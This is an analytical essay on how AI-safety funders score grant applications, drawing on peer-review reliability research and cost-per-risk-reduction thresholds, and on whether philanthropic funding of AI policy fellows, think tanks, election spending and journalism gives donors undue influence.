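In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued that politics changes too quickly for evaluators to judge a campaign by whether it followed its original plan. They recommended evaluating the advocates more than any single campaign, by looking at an organisation's ability to adapt, its strategy and its influence over time. They thought this depends more on trained judgement and knowledge of the people involved than on scientific method.

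Their argument supports funders' reliance on people's reputations, but it also supports the complaint that funders need more staff who know politics well enough to judge those reputations. Outsiders can seldom check the results. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive successes of AI safety grantmaking were too sensitive to publish, and advised prospective grantmakers to ask about them in private. Applicants whose best work is confidential can't publish their evidence either. If the researchers had quietly persuaded an agency to change a rule, they might need one of its officials to confirm it to the funder.

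## Do written scoring criteria lead to better decisions?

The director of the Center for AI Policy doubted that grantmakers would make good decisions on experience and instinct alone. People with research backgrounds may favour research without noticing, so in 2025 he proposed that funders write down what they value and score each application against it.

To write a rubric, a funder would name specific goals, give each a weight and define what evidence earns points. It would list the kinds of experience it wanted and award points for each kind present on the team, rather than asking whether the team had good experience. Grantmakers could still fund a low-scoring application or reject a high-scoring one if they wrote down why. The funder would not have to publish any of this.

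He had used such a system for five years while working on competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties in the western US, where federal law required written scoring. A programme that moved people quickly into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for raising their incomes. If the organisers could not count an outcome, they split it into parts, gave each part its own points and averaged the ratings of independent judges.

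The director argued that under such a system, a grantmaker who wanted to favour a weak project would have to lie about it, which most people who work for charities would dislike. This argument is convincing for apartments, but less so for a criterion like strategic judgement, where a grantmaker might not feel they were lying if they gave a generous 4 out of 5.

Housing programmes also resemble each other, and their results arrive within a year or so. An AI policy funder may have to compare a training course, a study of export controls and a campaign for a reporting law, and may never learn which of them reduced risk. The director saw this lack of feedback as a reason to distrust grantmakers' intuitions, but whoever sets the weights in a rubric has just as few results to learn from.

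A manager at the LTFF told the director that no functional fund in the world had "formalized grantmaking criteria". That was too strong, because the director could point to several foundations with detailed rubrics. One of them, Ability Central, gave five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for showing that the project was needed. The director disagreed with this weighting, but said he could criticise it only because the foundation had written it down. Mainstream philanthropy hasn't settled how to choose grants either. *The Unfinished Work of Choosing Well* (Brown, 2026) argues that foundations have become more interested in learning but still need to pay more attention to how they make judgements.

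### One application, two sets of weights

Suppose a funder uses five criteria to score the two researchers' plan to advise congressional staff on AI accident reporting, and funds any proposal that gets at least 60 points out of 100. One grantmaker puts most weight on the possible benefits, and another on experience and safety.

| Criterion | Score out of 10 | Weight, benefits first | Points | Weight, caution first | Points |
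|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing policy | 8 | 30 | 24 | 15 | 12 |
| Value of the policy | 7 | 30 | 21 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Track record | 3 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 9 |
| Protection against harm | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Value for money | 8 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | | 100 | 67.5 | 100 | 54.5 |

The grantmakers agree on every score, but one would fund the project and the other would refuse it. Using the rubric has helped them find the source of their disagreement, though not resolve it. Bergal and Hilton might have found this useful in 2022, when they took some time to work out that they disagreed mainly about how good the proposed policies were.

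A funder should set the weight of each criterion before anyone reads the applications. Otherwise a grantmaker who likes the researchers can choose defensible weights that make their score high enough for a grant.

Adding up points can also give a high score to a group that wants a worthless policy. If it had perfect scores on the other four criteria, it would get 70 points from the first grantmaker and 85 from the second. Grantmakers ought to multiply the policy's value by the chance of achieving it, so that a worthless policy scores zero. A simple fix is to require a minimum score on the most important criteria. Nuño Sempere, in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, advises against rubrics because a project that scores twice as high as another is not necessarily twice as valuable, and may even be worse if the weights are poor.

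The LTFF manager also objected that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. A single rubric would have worked against this. The director suggested that such managers could each write their own criteria. The benefits-first grantmaker could then argue for the researchers, and colleagues would at least know why that grantmaker was enthusiastic about them.

### Counting meetings

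Another grantmaker worried that people would game explicit targets. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it is used as a target. If a funder rewards meetings with congressional staff, an advocacy group can schedule many meetings with junior aides who have no influence over AI policy.

Suppose a funder gives a group one point for every 20 meetings it holds, up to 10 points. A group that holds 40 long meetings with staff of the two committees that matter gets 2 points, while one that visits 200 offices for ten minutes each gets 10.

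The director's answer was to add a score for meeting quality, and to keep adding factors until the total reasonably approximated what the funder wanted. The funder might count only meetings after which the staff asked for more help. That is harder to fake, but it gives the group a reason to avoid sceptical offices, where a first meeting may do more good but seldom leads to a second.

He also pointed out that nobody objects to checklists for restaurant inspectors, because a kitchen cannot easily look clean without being clean. In his own work he had counted the people sleeping in shelters and checked that the beds were clean. These measures work because a clean bed is much of what the funder is paying for. An advocacy group holds meetings to help get a law passed, and the law is in turn meant to lower risk, so a group can score well on meetings and achieve nothing.

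The director thought that, with a five-page rubric, inflating results to win a $1 million grant would usually not be worth a group's time. That seems optimistic for a group whose survival depends on the money. If spending $20,000 of staff time on padding the figures raised its chance of winning by five percentage points, the padding would bring in $50,000 on average. Letting grantmakers override the total is better protection, because a grantmaker who notices the 200 short visits can ignore the points.

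### Do reviewers with the same criteria agree?

Most of the evidence on scoring comes from science funders, which handle thousands of applications and keep the scores. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, asks reviewers to score applications from 1 to 9 on each of five criteria and overall.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about which applications were better. The reviewers had all received the same instructions but differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The director's proposal might help with this, because it defines what earns each point.

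The result is not as bad as it looks, because all 25 applications were strong. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) pointed out in *When zero may not be zero* that the NIH had eventually funded every one, so they came from roughly the top 18%. Reviewers who can easily tell strong applications from weak ones may still disagree about which of two strong ones is better. Across the full range of applications at the NIH and another research funder, Erosheva and colleagues estimated that more than 60% of the variation in scores came from differences between the applications.

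Existential-risk funders need to both reject weak applications and choose among good ones. The LTFF's managers could probably agree on most of the applications they desk-rejected, but the hard decisions were about those near the threshold, which by definition had similar scores. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports the same pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. A rubric is therefore likely to help more with screening out weak proposals than with choosing among good ones.

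Averaging scores from more reviewers makes them more reliable, but it takes many reviewers. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, all eventually funded. They estimated that averaging three reviewers' overall scores gave a reliability of 0.2, and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count past grants and publications. Forscher and colleagues note that such counts are reliable but not necessarily valid. A rubric that awards points for past policy papers could therefore produce consistent scores and still favour the wrong people.

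*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study and covers a wider range of applications. It uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all of which used a seven-point scale. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, and the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. About two people must approve a typical Coefficient grant, and two of the Norwegian reviewers would reach a reliability of only 0.31 to 0.45. Grantmakers may spend longer on each application than these reviewers did, but they also talk to each other, so their judgements are less independent.

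The harm done by unreliable scoring depends on how many applications the funder can support. Suppose it funds the top-scoring fifth, scores and true merit both follow a bell curve, and reviewers' errors are random. With a reliability of 0.2, about 41% of the funded applications would belong in the top fifth on merit. This rises to 57% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.75. If the funder chose at random, it would be 20%. Even unreliable scores are therefore much better than chance, but the funder will still turn away many of the best applicants.

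Clearer criteria would probably help only a little. Hesselberg and colleagues expect small gains from them and from more structured reviews. They found that consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, while most of it arose from particular applications or from how a particular reviewer read one. Specialist reviewers disagreed about 15% more than others, which suggests that hiring former congressional staff might improve a funder's decisions without making them more consistent.

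These studies do not test the director's main claim. Reviewers at the NIH and the Norwegian funders already had a common scale and mostly common criteria, so the results show how much reviewers disagree even with a basic rubric, but not how much worse they would have done without one. Disagreement is not inevitable, since *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed nearly 25,000 applications for EU research funding.

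Discussion can make a funder's scores look more reliable than they are. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between panels was slightly below zero. Grantmakers who want to know how much they really agree should therefore write down their scores before the meeting.

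### Do scores predict results?

Reviewers can agree and all be wrong, so it matters more whether the projects they score highly turn out well. Two economists studied more than 130,000 projects the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared projects from the same field and year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. Projects with scores about 10 percentile points worse had, on average, 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. So the reviewers had noticed something about the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs.

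Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 projects that had scored in the top 20%. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the differences in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a project in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% under random selection. The two analyses are compatible because reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones without being able to rank the strong ones.

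Both Fang and colleagues and Forscher and colleagues therefore suggest a lottery among applications that are good enough. A policy funder would first have to exclude any whose proposed work might do serious harm. A lottery would also let the funder compare winners with equally promising losers, though it would learn little from only ten advocacy groups. A lottery might work better for fellowships, where Sempere proposes a similar comparison between people who just made it into a programme and people who just missed.

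The strongest evidence for formal scoring comes from outside grantmaking. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies that compared how accurately experts and formulas predicted human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Related research suggests that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. A funder could therefore have grantmakers interview applicants and score each criterion, then use a weighted formula to calculate the total.

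But a policy funder cannot test its weights against catastrophes avoided, as researchers could test those formulas against what happened to the patients. It could test them against nearer outcomes, such as whether a committee adopts an applicant's wording within two years, and adjust them after fifty or a hundred grants. The funder would then learn to predict committee decisions, which is useful only if the wording is good.

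The same records could show whether overriding the rubric helps. Suppose grantmakers fund ten applications that scored below the bar and write down what they expect from each. If those projects meet their targets as often as the high-scoring ones, the grantmakers probably know something the rubric misses. If the projects nearly always fall short, the grantmakers should override the rubric less often.

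### Risk reduction per dollar

A funder could skip the points and estimate directly how much each project reduces existential risk. An LTFF manager suggested to the director that funders count the "micro-dooms" a project averts, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms. Counting micro-dooms would put campaigns and research projects on the same scale. It would also avoid the problem of the worthless policy, which would avert none.

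By 2025 the manager had come to think that such estimates were very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. The director replied that even a rough number is better than none. He argued that grantmakers who could not estimate a project's value to within a factor of ten did not know enough to pick individual grants. That goes too far, because a grantmaker with no idea how much an accident-reporting law would reduce risk may still be able to tell which of two teams is more likely to get it passed.

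The researchers want $500,000 over two years. Suppose they have a 4% chance of getting their law passed, and the law would cut existential risk by 0.02%, or 200 micro-dooms. The grant would then avert 8 micro-dooms on average, at $62,500 each. If the law would cut risk by only 0.002%, averting each micro-doom would cost $625,000. Two reasonable people could easily disagree tenfold about the law's effect, and nobody could prove either of them wrong.

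The funder also has to decide how much to pay for a given reduction in risk. Sempere measures risk in basis points, each equal to 100 micro-dooms, and lists other people's answers. Linch Zhang's gut feeling was $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Another answer was $3.5 billion, and Sempere's own early answer was more than $70 billion. The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. Sempere cites a model in which $8–20 billion cuts risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. Since 0.6% is 60 basis points, the figure should be $133–333 million.

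Sempere thinks some of the high answers confuse what a thing is worth with what a buyer should pay. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy an excellent pair for under $500. Likewise, preventing a catastrophe may be worth trillions, but a funder with a limited budget should still look for the cheapest way to do it.

He proposes three thresholds of his own:

| Threshold | Typical cost per basis point | How he would use it |
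|---|---|---|
| All existential-risk money divided by all existential risk | $5.4 million | Fund enthusiastically if the project is cheaper |
| Technical AI safety research | $27 million | Fund if the project is cheaper |
| The largest effort humanity could plausibly make | $3 billion | Reject if the project costs more |

The optimistic version of the researchers' project costs $6.25 million per basis point, which narrowly misses the most ambitious threshold and easily meets the middle one. The pessimistic version costs $62.5 million per basis point and misses both, though it would be cheap by Zhang's standard.

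The middle threshold is very uncertain because it rests on guesses that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and that it has between 300 and 10,000 members. The resulting cost ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The $27 million in the table is the median, and the mean is about 3,500 times as high because a few simulated outcomes are enormously expensive. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, doubted several of the inputs. A funder could still use the $3 billion limit to reject hopeless proposals, but it should not refuse the researchers because their work costs $30 million per basis point instead of $27 million.

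### What scoring would cost

The director thought large funders could easily afford proper rubrics. He noted that foundations typically spend 11–15% on overhead and that Coefficient gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance. He calculated that 5% of a normal overhead budget would provide at least $600,000 a year. On exactly $100 million, the range is $550,000 to $750,000, so his minimum is slightly too high unless overhead is at least 12% or the grants total somewhat more. Even if a lean funder spent only 5% on overhead, the same share would provide $250,000, enough to pay someone to design a rubric.

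Using the rubric takes more time than writing it. If three people each spent two extra hours on each of 1,000 applications a year, that would add 6,000 hours, or three to four full-time jobs, which is a lot for a field with so few grantmakers. Scoring only the 250 applications that passed a first look would take 1,500 hours, less than one job. Language models could do some of the scoring cheaply, but a funder would find it hard to check their scores against its staff's. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that low agreement among human reviewers limits how closely any other method can match them.

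The director guessed that an analyst could write criteria and run one grant round in three months for about $50,000, and that hiring one might make sense for a donor with as little as $100,000 to give. That donor would have $50,000 left for grants, which would have to do twice as much good per dollar to make up for the analyst's fee. A donor with $1 million would need grants that were only about 5% better.

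## When does funding policy work become undue influence?

Better scoring would help a funder find the grants most likely to change policy. Some critics object to private donors trying to change policy, however well they choose their grants, because voters cannot remove a donor who helps to shape the law.

### Five routes from a grant to a law

Suppose a donor with $250,000 wants Congress to make AI companies report accidents. The donor could pay the two researchers to keep studying the question, or pay for one of them to work in a senator's office. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains technology specialists and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. In 2023 most of its fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, so funding one for two years would cost $210,000 plus benefits and training. The donor could also hire a lobbyist or fund a journalist who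 covers AI accidents. With personal money, the donor could give to a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

| Route | Who acts | What the public can see | What a critic could object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers write; officials choose whether to read | Private foundations list their grants in tax returns; other donors may stay anonymous | The donor picks the questions |
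| Paid fellows | A fellow works under an official's direction | Horizon publishes its fellows' names | An outsider pays someone who may help to draft the law |
| Lobbying | A lobbyist asks for a specific law | Federal lobbyists register their clients and issues, but seldom their clients' donors | Money buys access that most citizens lack |
| Journalism and public campaigns | Reporters or campaigners address voters | Mostly whatever the publisher or group chooses to reveal | The audience may not know who paid |
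| Election spending | A super PAC or other group backs or attacks candidates | Super PACs name their donors; 501(c)(4) groups usually need not | Politicians may come to fear or owe the donor |

US disclosure rules are strictest for election adverts, which everyone recognises as persuasion. They are much looser for research, even though officials are more likely to take it on trust. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described a new group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, that had already met two dozen lawmakers. Its first funding came from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

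### Power without accountability

The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power that is not subject to the usual checks. Customers can leave a company that makes bad products and voters can remove a politician with bad policies, but a foundation answers to neither group, and its grantees have good reason to flatter it. Taxpayers also share the cost through the donor's tax deduction, whether or not they like the charity's aims.

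Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can be objectionable even when it does good, because it can create unequal relationships in which donors make decisions for other people that citizens ought to make together.

These arguments apply even to a donor with no selfish motive who backs a good law. Suppose the accident-reporting law would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and everyone who argued for it told the truth. Congress might still have spent its limited time on accident reporting, instead of on AI systems that discriminate against job applicants, because one rich person cared more about accidents. People who cared more about discrimination had no comparable way to reach the committee, and they cannot vote the donor out if the law turns out badly.

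Donors can also affect which ideas reach officials. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) traced much of the money for existential-risk research to a few technology fortunes. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on AI risks, not all of them existential, and $99 million for biosecurity.

Cremer and Kemp argued that the field relied on a "techno-utopian approach" built on three uncommon beliefs: that it would be valuable for humans to become more than human, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything else. By the original definition of existential risk, a fair and sustainable civilisation that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They thought this outlook appeared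 to appeal to key funders, and that it was undemocratic to tie the study of human survival to the beliefs of a powerful minority.

If researchers who reject those beliefs find it harder to get funding, officials who consult the field will hear less disagreement than there is. Cremer and Kemp show that the money was concentrated and that one set of ideas was dominant, but not that the money caused the dominance. They point out that two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had 1,046 citations between them while an alternative framework had 24. But the Bostrom papers date from 2002 and 2013 and the alternative from 2018, so his had more time to be cited.

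A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a 2023 forum post, cited the campaigner Holly Elmore. She had written that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they could lose influence by doing so.

One reply to the critics is that industry also spends money to influence policy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro 2023) reports that in 2022 five big technology companies, among them Google and Microsoft, put almost $69 million into federal lobbying. If existential-risk donors withdrew, officials would hear even more from companies with profits at stake. This is a good reason to let the donors take part, but it does not answer Saunders-Hastings, because competition between two rich groups still leaves out people who aren't rich.

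Officials are also free to ignore a report or decline to host a fellow, but that freedom means less in an office where nobody else knows enough about AI to check what the fellow says.

Reich also sees benefits in private funding. He thinks foundations can add to the variety of ideas in a democracy and support long-term experiments that are unprofitable for companies and bring politicians no reward before the next election. Existential-risk research fits that description well. But his argument depends on having many donors who think differently, so in a field with one dominant funder it mainly supports finding more donors.

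All three replies are most convincing when officials know who paid for the advice they receive and can easily get other advice, and when advisers can disagree with the donor without losing their jobs. The less these conditions hold, the more reason there is to call the influence undue.

### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's account of the report, the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network behind the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules restraining technology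 companies.

Lazzaro called this influence covert, which was too strong. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* had advertised the programme and named congressional offices among the possible hosts. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such fellows.

Horizon took over the programme as a separate nonprofit. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded to the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and given almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but he said he had run it independently from the start. Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows set their agenda with their hosts, and refused money from donors who seemed to want to influence specific policy outcomes.

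Horizon did not quickly become independent of its first donors' money. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

The newspaper also quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who has argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. The newspaper's examples mostly concern limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. One fellow worked on these limits for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks hosted another, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to give US buyers priority over foreign ones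 for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many national security hawks also favour export limits, so Banks might well have introduced it anyway.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Politico's reporting also covered RAND, a large think tank that works mainly for governments. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and another $10.5 million in October. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both gifts as he chose, and used them partly for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. At the end of October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

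Matheny had told a RAND meeting that month that RAND's analyses had informed a forthcoming "key executive action". In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, told Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress about six weeks earlier. Cruz also cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. A RAND spokesperson had described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. The House science committee had also raised concerns about RAND's influence on federal AI safety research, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

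The drafts are good evidence that RAND influenced the order. The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence, since officials could have heard the same ideas from others. Neither shows that Open Philanthropy decided what RAND would recommend. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

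Giving Matheny a free hand made it harder for the donor to dictate results, but it also made the donor's effect harder to trace, because the grant pages do not list which studies the money paid for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that a new government can undo this kind of influence. Open Philanthropy continued to support RAND. Its gifts included another $6 million for RAND's technology and security policy centre and $2.5 million in May 2025, the latter recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

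### The administration's attacks on effective altruism

Critics in 2023 feared that Open Philanthropy's network would shield AI companies from regulation. The Trump administration has made nearly the opposite complaint. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would favour it. He has also described organisations linked to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher rules, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

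The attacks intensified in September 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, one of its under-secretaries, had called the movement's ideology dangerous. A White House memo accused effective altruists of putting shrimp before families, a reference to their work on animal welfare. Trump's allies also tried to make Anthropic's chief executive the face of AI "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

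Criticism has also come from the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of increasingly giving their money to each other instead of to distant strangers.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that some of the movement's ideas were strange enough that people could honestly misinterpret them. He also said that for many years global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI had. The philosopher Peter Singer was less conciliatory. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he replied that donors following the movement's principles had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives.

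Most of the administration's attacks concern what effective altruists believe, so better safeguards on grants would not have prevented them. They fit Ian David Moss's 2022 prediction that famous allies would shape the movement's reputation more than any small policy project would. The attacks came amid prominent warnings about AI from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and no grantee's mistake seems to have provoked them. The attacks may not have persuaded many people. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

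### AI money in the 2026 elections

Charities are not allowed to support candidates, so the election money came from individuals, companies and political groups. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 cycle. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4) group combined.

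Their main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, wrote that such industry-backed groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies.

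Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor and effective altruist, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted him to donate. He worried that politicians would keep quiet about AI if they feared that a rich opponent would attack them. Leading the Future told the safety donors in reply that any AI law would need 60 Senate votes, so people serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

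Eliosoff is making a version of the argument that industry spends too, but the safety side ended up spending more. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that by 6 November, super PACs that wanted stricter rules had spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million for the industry's side. On the industry side, Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in mid-October, and a large reserve can frighten candidates even if nobody spends it. The safety side also had support from within the industry. Anthropic backed Public First, a safety group that gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law.

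Gage also reports that all 11 candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and another group, Tomorrow Together, lost. This is poor evidence of how much the money achieved, because political groups often choose opponents who are already vulnerable. If each candidate had a 50% chance of losing without the spending, the chance of all 11 losing would be about 1 in 2,000. If each had a 90% chance of losing anyway, it would be 31%, and a national swing against one party would make it higher still.

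Nonpartisanship was hard to maintain. Eliosoff gave to candidates of both parties, and Guardrails Alliance opposed both Democrats and Republicans. But the group's director told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion about AI and urged Democrats to take advantage. Some Democrats complained that the group could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate by opposing members of their own party. A research institute with the same donors as such a campaign may find it harder to convince a Republican office that its advice is neutral.

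### Ten million dollars for journalism

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, pledged to give newsrooms and other reporting projects $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026) first reported the pledge in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first grants went to NPR, the US public radio network, which received $480,000 for a video podcast about AI and $250,000 for a desk that covers AI, politics and money, according to Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026).

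Coefficient Giving supplied $23.1 million of the $26 million Tarbell has received, or 89%, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of grants. Someone who sees only Tarbell's name on a podcast would not know that most of Tarbell's money comes from one funder.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the news site whose campaign finance tracker supplied Gage's spending totals. Those totals come from Federal Election Commission filings, so readers can check them. Readers would find it much harder to check which stories a newsroom would have covered without the grant.

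AI companies fund journalism too. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculated that OpenAI had given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years, two and a half times Tarbell's pledge. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, thinks nonprofit newsrooms should not vet donors for their politics. He argues that rejecting some donors might make readers doubt the newsroom's coverage of them and assume that it endorses the rest.

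Many nonprofit newsrooms instead try to separate donors from editors. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* sets out a standard from the Institute for Nonprofit News, under which donors have no right to review or influence articles. Under this standard, a donor cannot change a story about AI accidents but can still increase the number of such stories by paying for a reporter to cover them.

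### Do the safeguards work?

Party balance is the easiest safeguard to check. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so the programme does not obviously favour the Democrats. But donors whose main interest is AI policy could gain influence in both parties, and the export bills that the newspaper raised concerns about had Republican support. The newspaper also found that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, which is better evidence of independence.

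Horizon also gives donors no say over fellows' work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026) says Horizon pays the salary while the host supervises and directs everything the fellow does. Even so, whoever selects the fellows can influence policy without giving instructions. Suppose 20% of qualified applicants shared the donor's priorities but 60% of the chosen fellows did. Fifteen congressional placements would then include nine such fellows instead of three. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology. It could support that claim by publishing an anonymous comparison of the policy views of accepted and rejected applicants.

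Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. That is a success for a training programme, but it doesn't show whether the programme has undue influence, and a critic might see it as evidence that the influence is becoming permanent.

Researchers could test for influence more directly. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so some offices make an offer but do not get a fellow. Comparing those offices' later AI bills with those of the offices that fellows chose would give some idea of what difference a fellow makes. The comparison would be imperfect, because fellows probably prefer offices already active on AI.

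Evidence from corporate giving suggests that a nonprofit's formal independence is not enough to prevent undue influence. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021) that soon after a US company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same proposed federal rules as the company, and the two used more similar language. Existential-risk funders usually have less commercial motives, but their grantees also depend on further grants.

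A funder could reduce that dependence by capping its share of a grantee's income, but the grantee could lose much of its funding. Tarbell's other funders have given about $2.9 million, so under a 50% cap Coefficient could have given only that much, instead of $23.1 million. RAND is in a stronger position. *How We're Funded* reports that RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, so it could survive losing one of them, though a small centre within RAND might not.

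One clear benefit of disclosure is that it has helped critics find the connections. Reporters traced the money behind Horizon and RAND partly because Open Philanthropy published its grants. This brought Open Philanthropy bad publicity that an anonymous donor would have avoided, so funders who disclose more may look worse than those who disclose less. The public record also has gaps. The Washington Examiner found that Horizon had received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose donor-advised funds can conceal the original donors.

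Few officials have time to search grant databases, so a funder could require grantees to name their main donors at the start of any meeting with an official and on the first page of any briefing. The disclosure would take a minute of the meeting, and the official could then decide whether to ask somebody else as well.

US law keeps charities out of elections, and a funder can go further by paying for research and campaigning through separate organisations with separate staff. This separation protects the research if the campaigners exaggerate, but it may protect the researchers' reputation less, because outsiders often treat everyone with the same donors as one group. Curi's report on the $48 million, for example, mentions Coefficient's grants to AI safety groups alongside the researchers' personal campaign donations.

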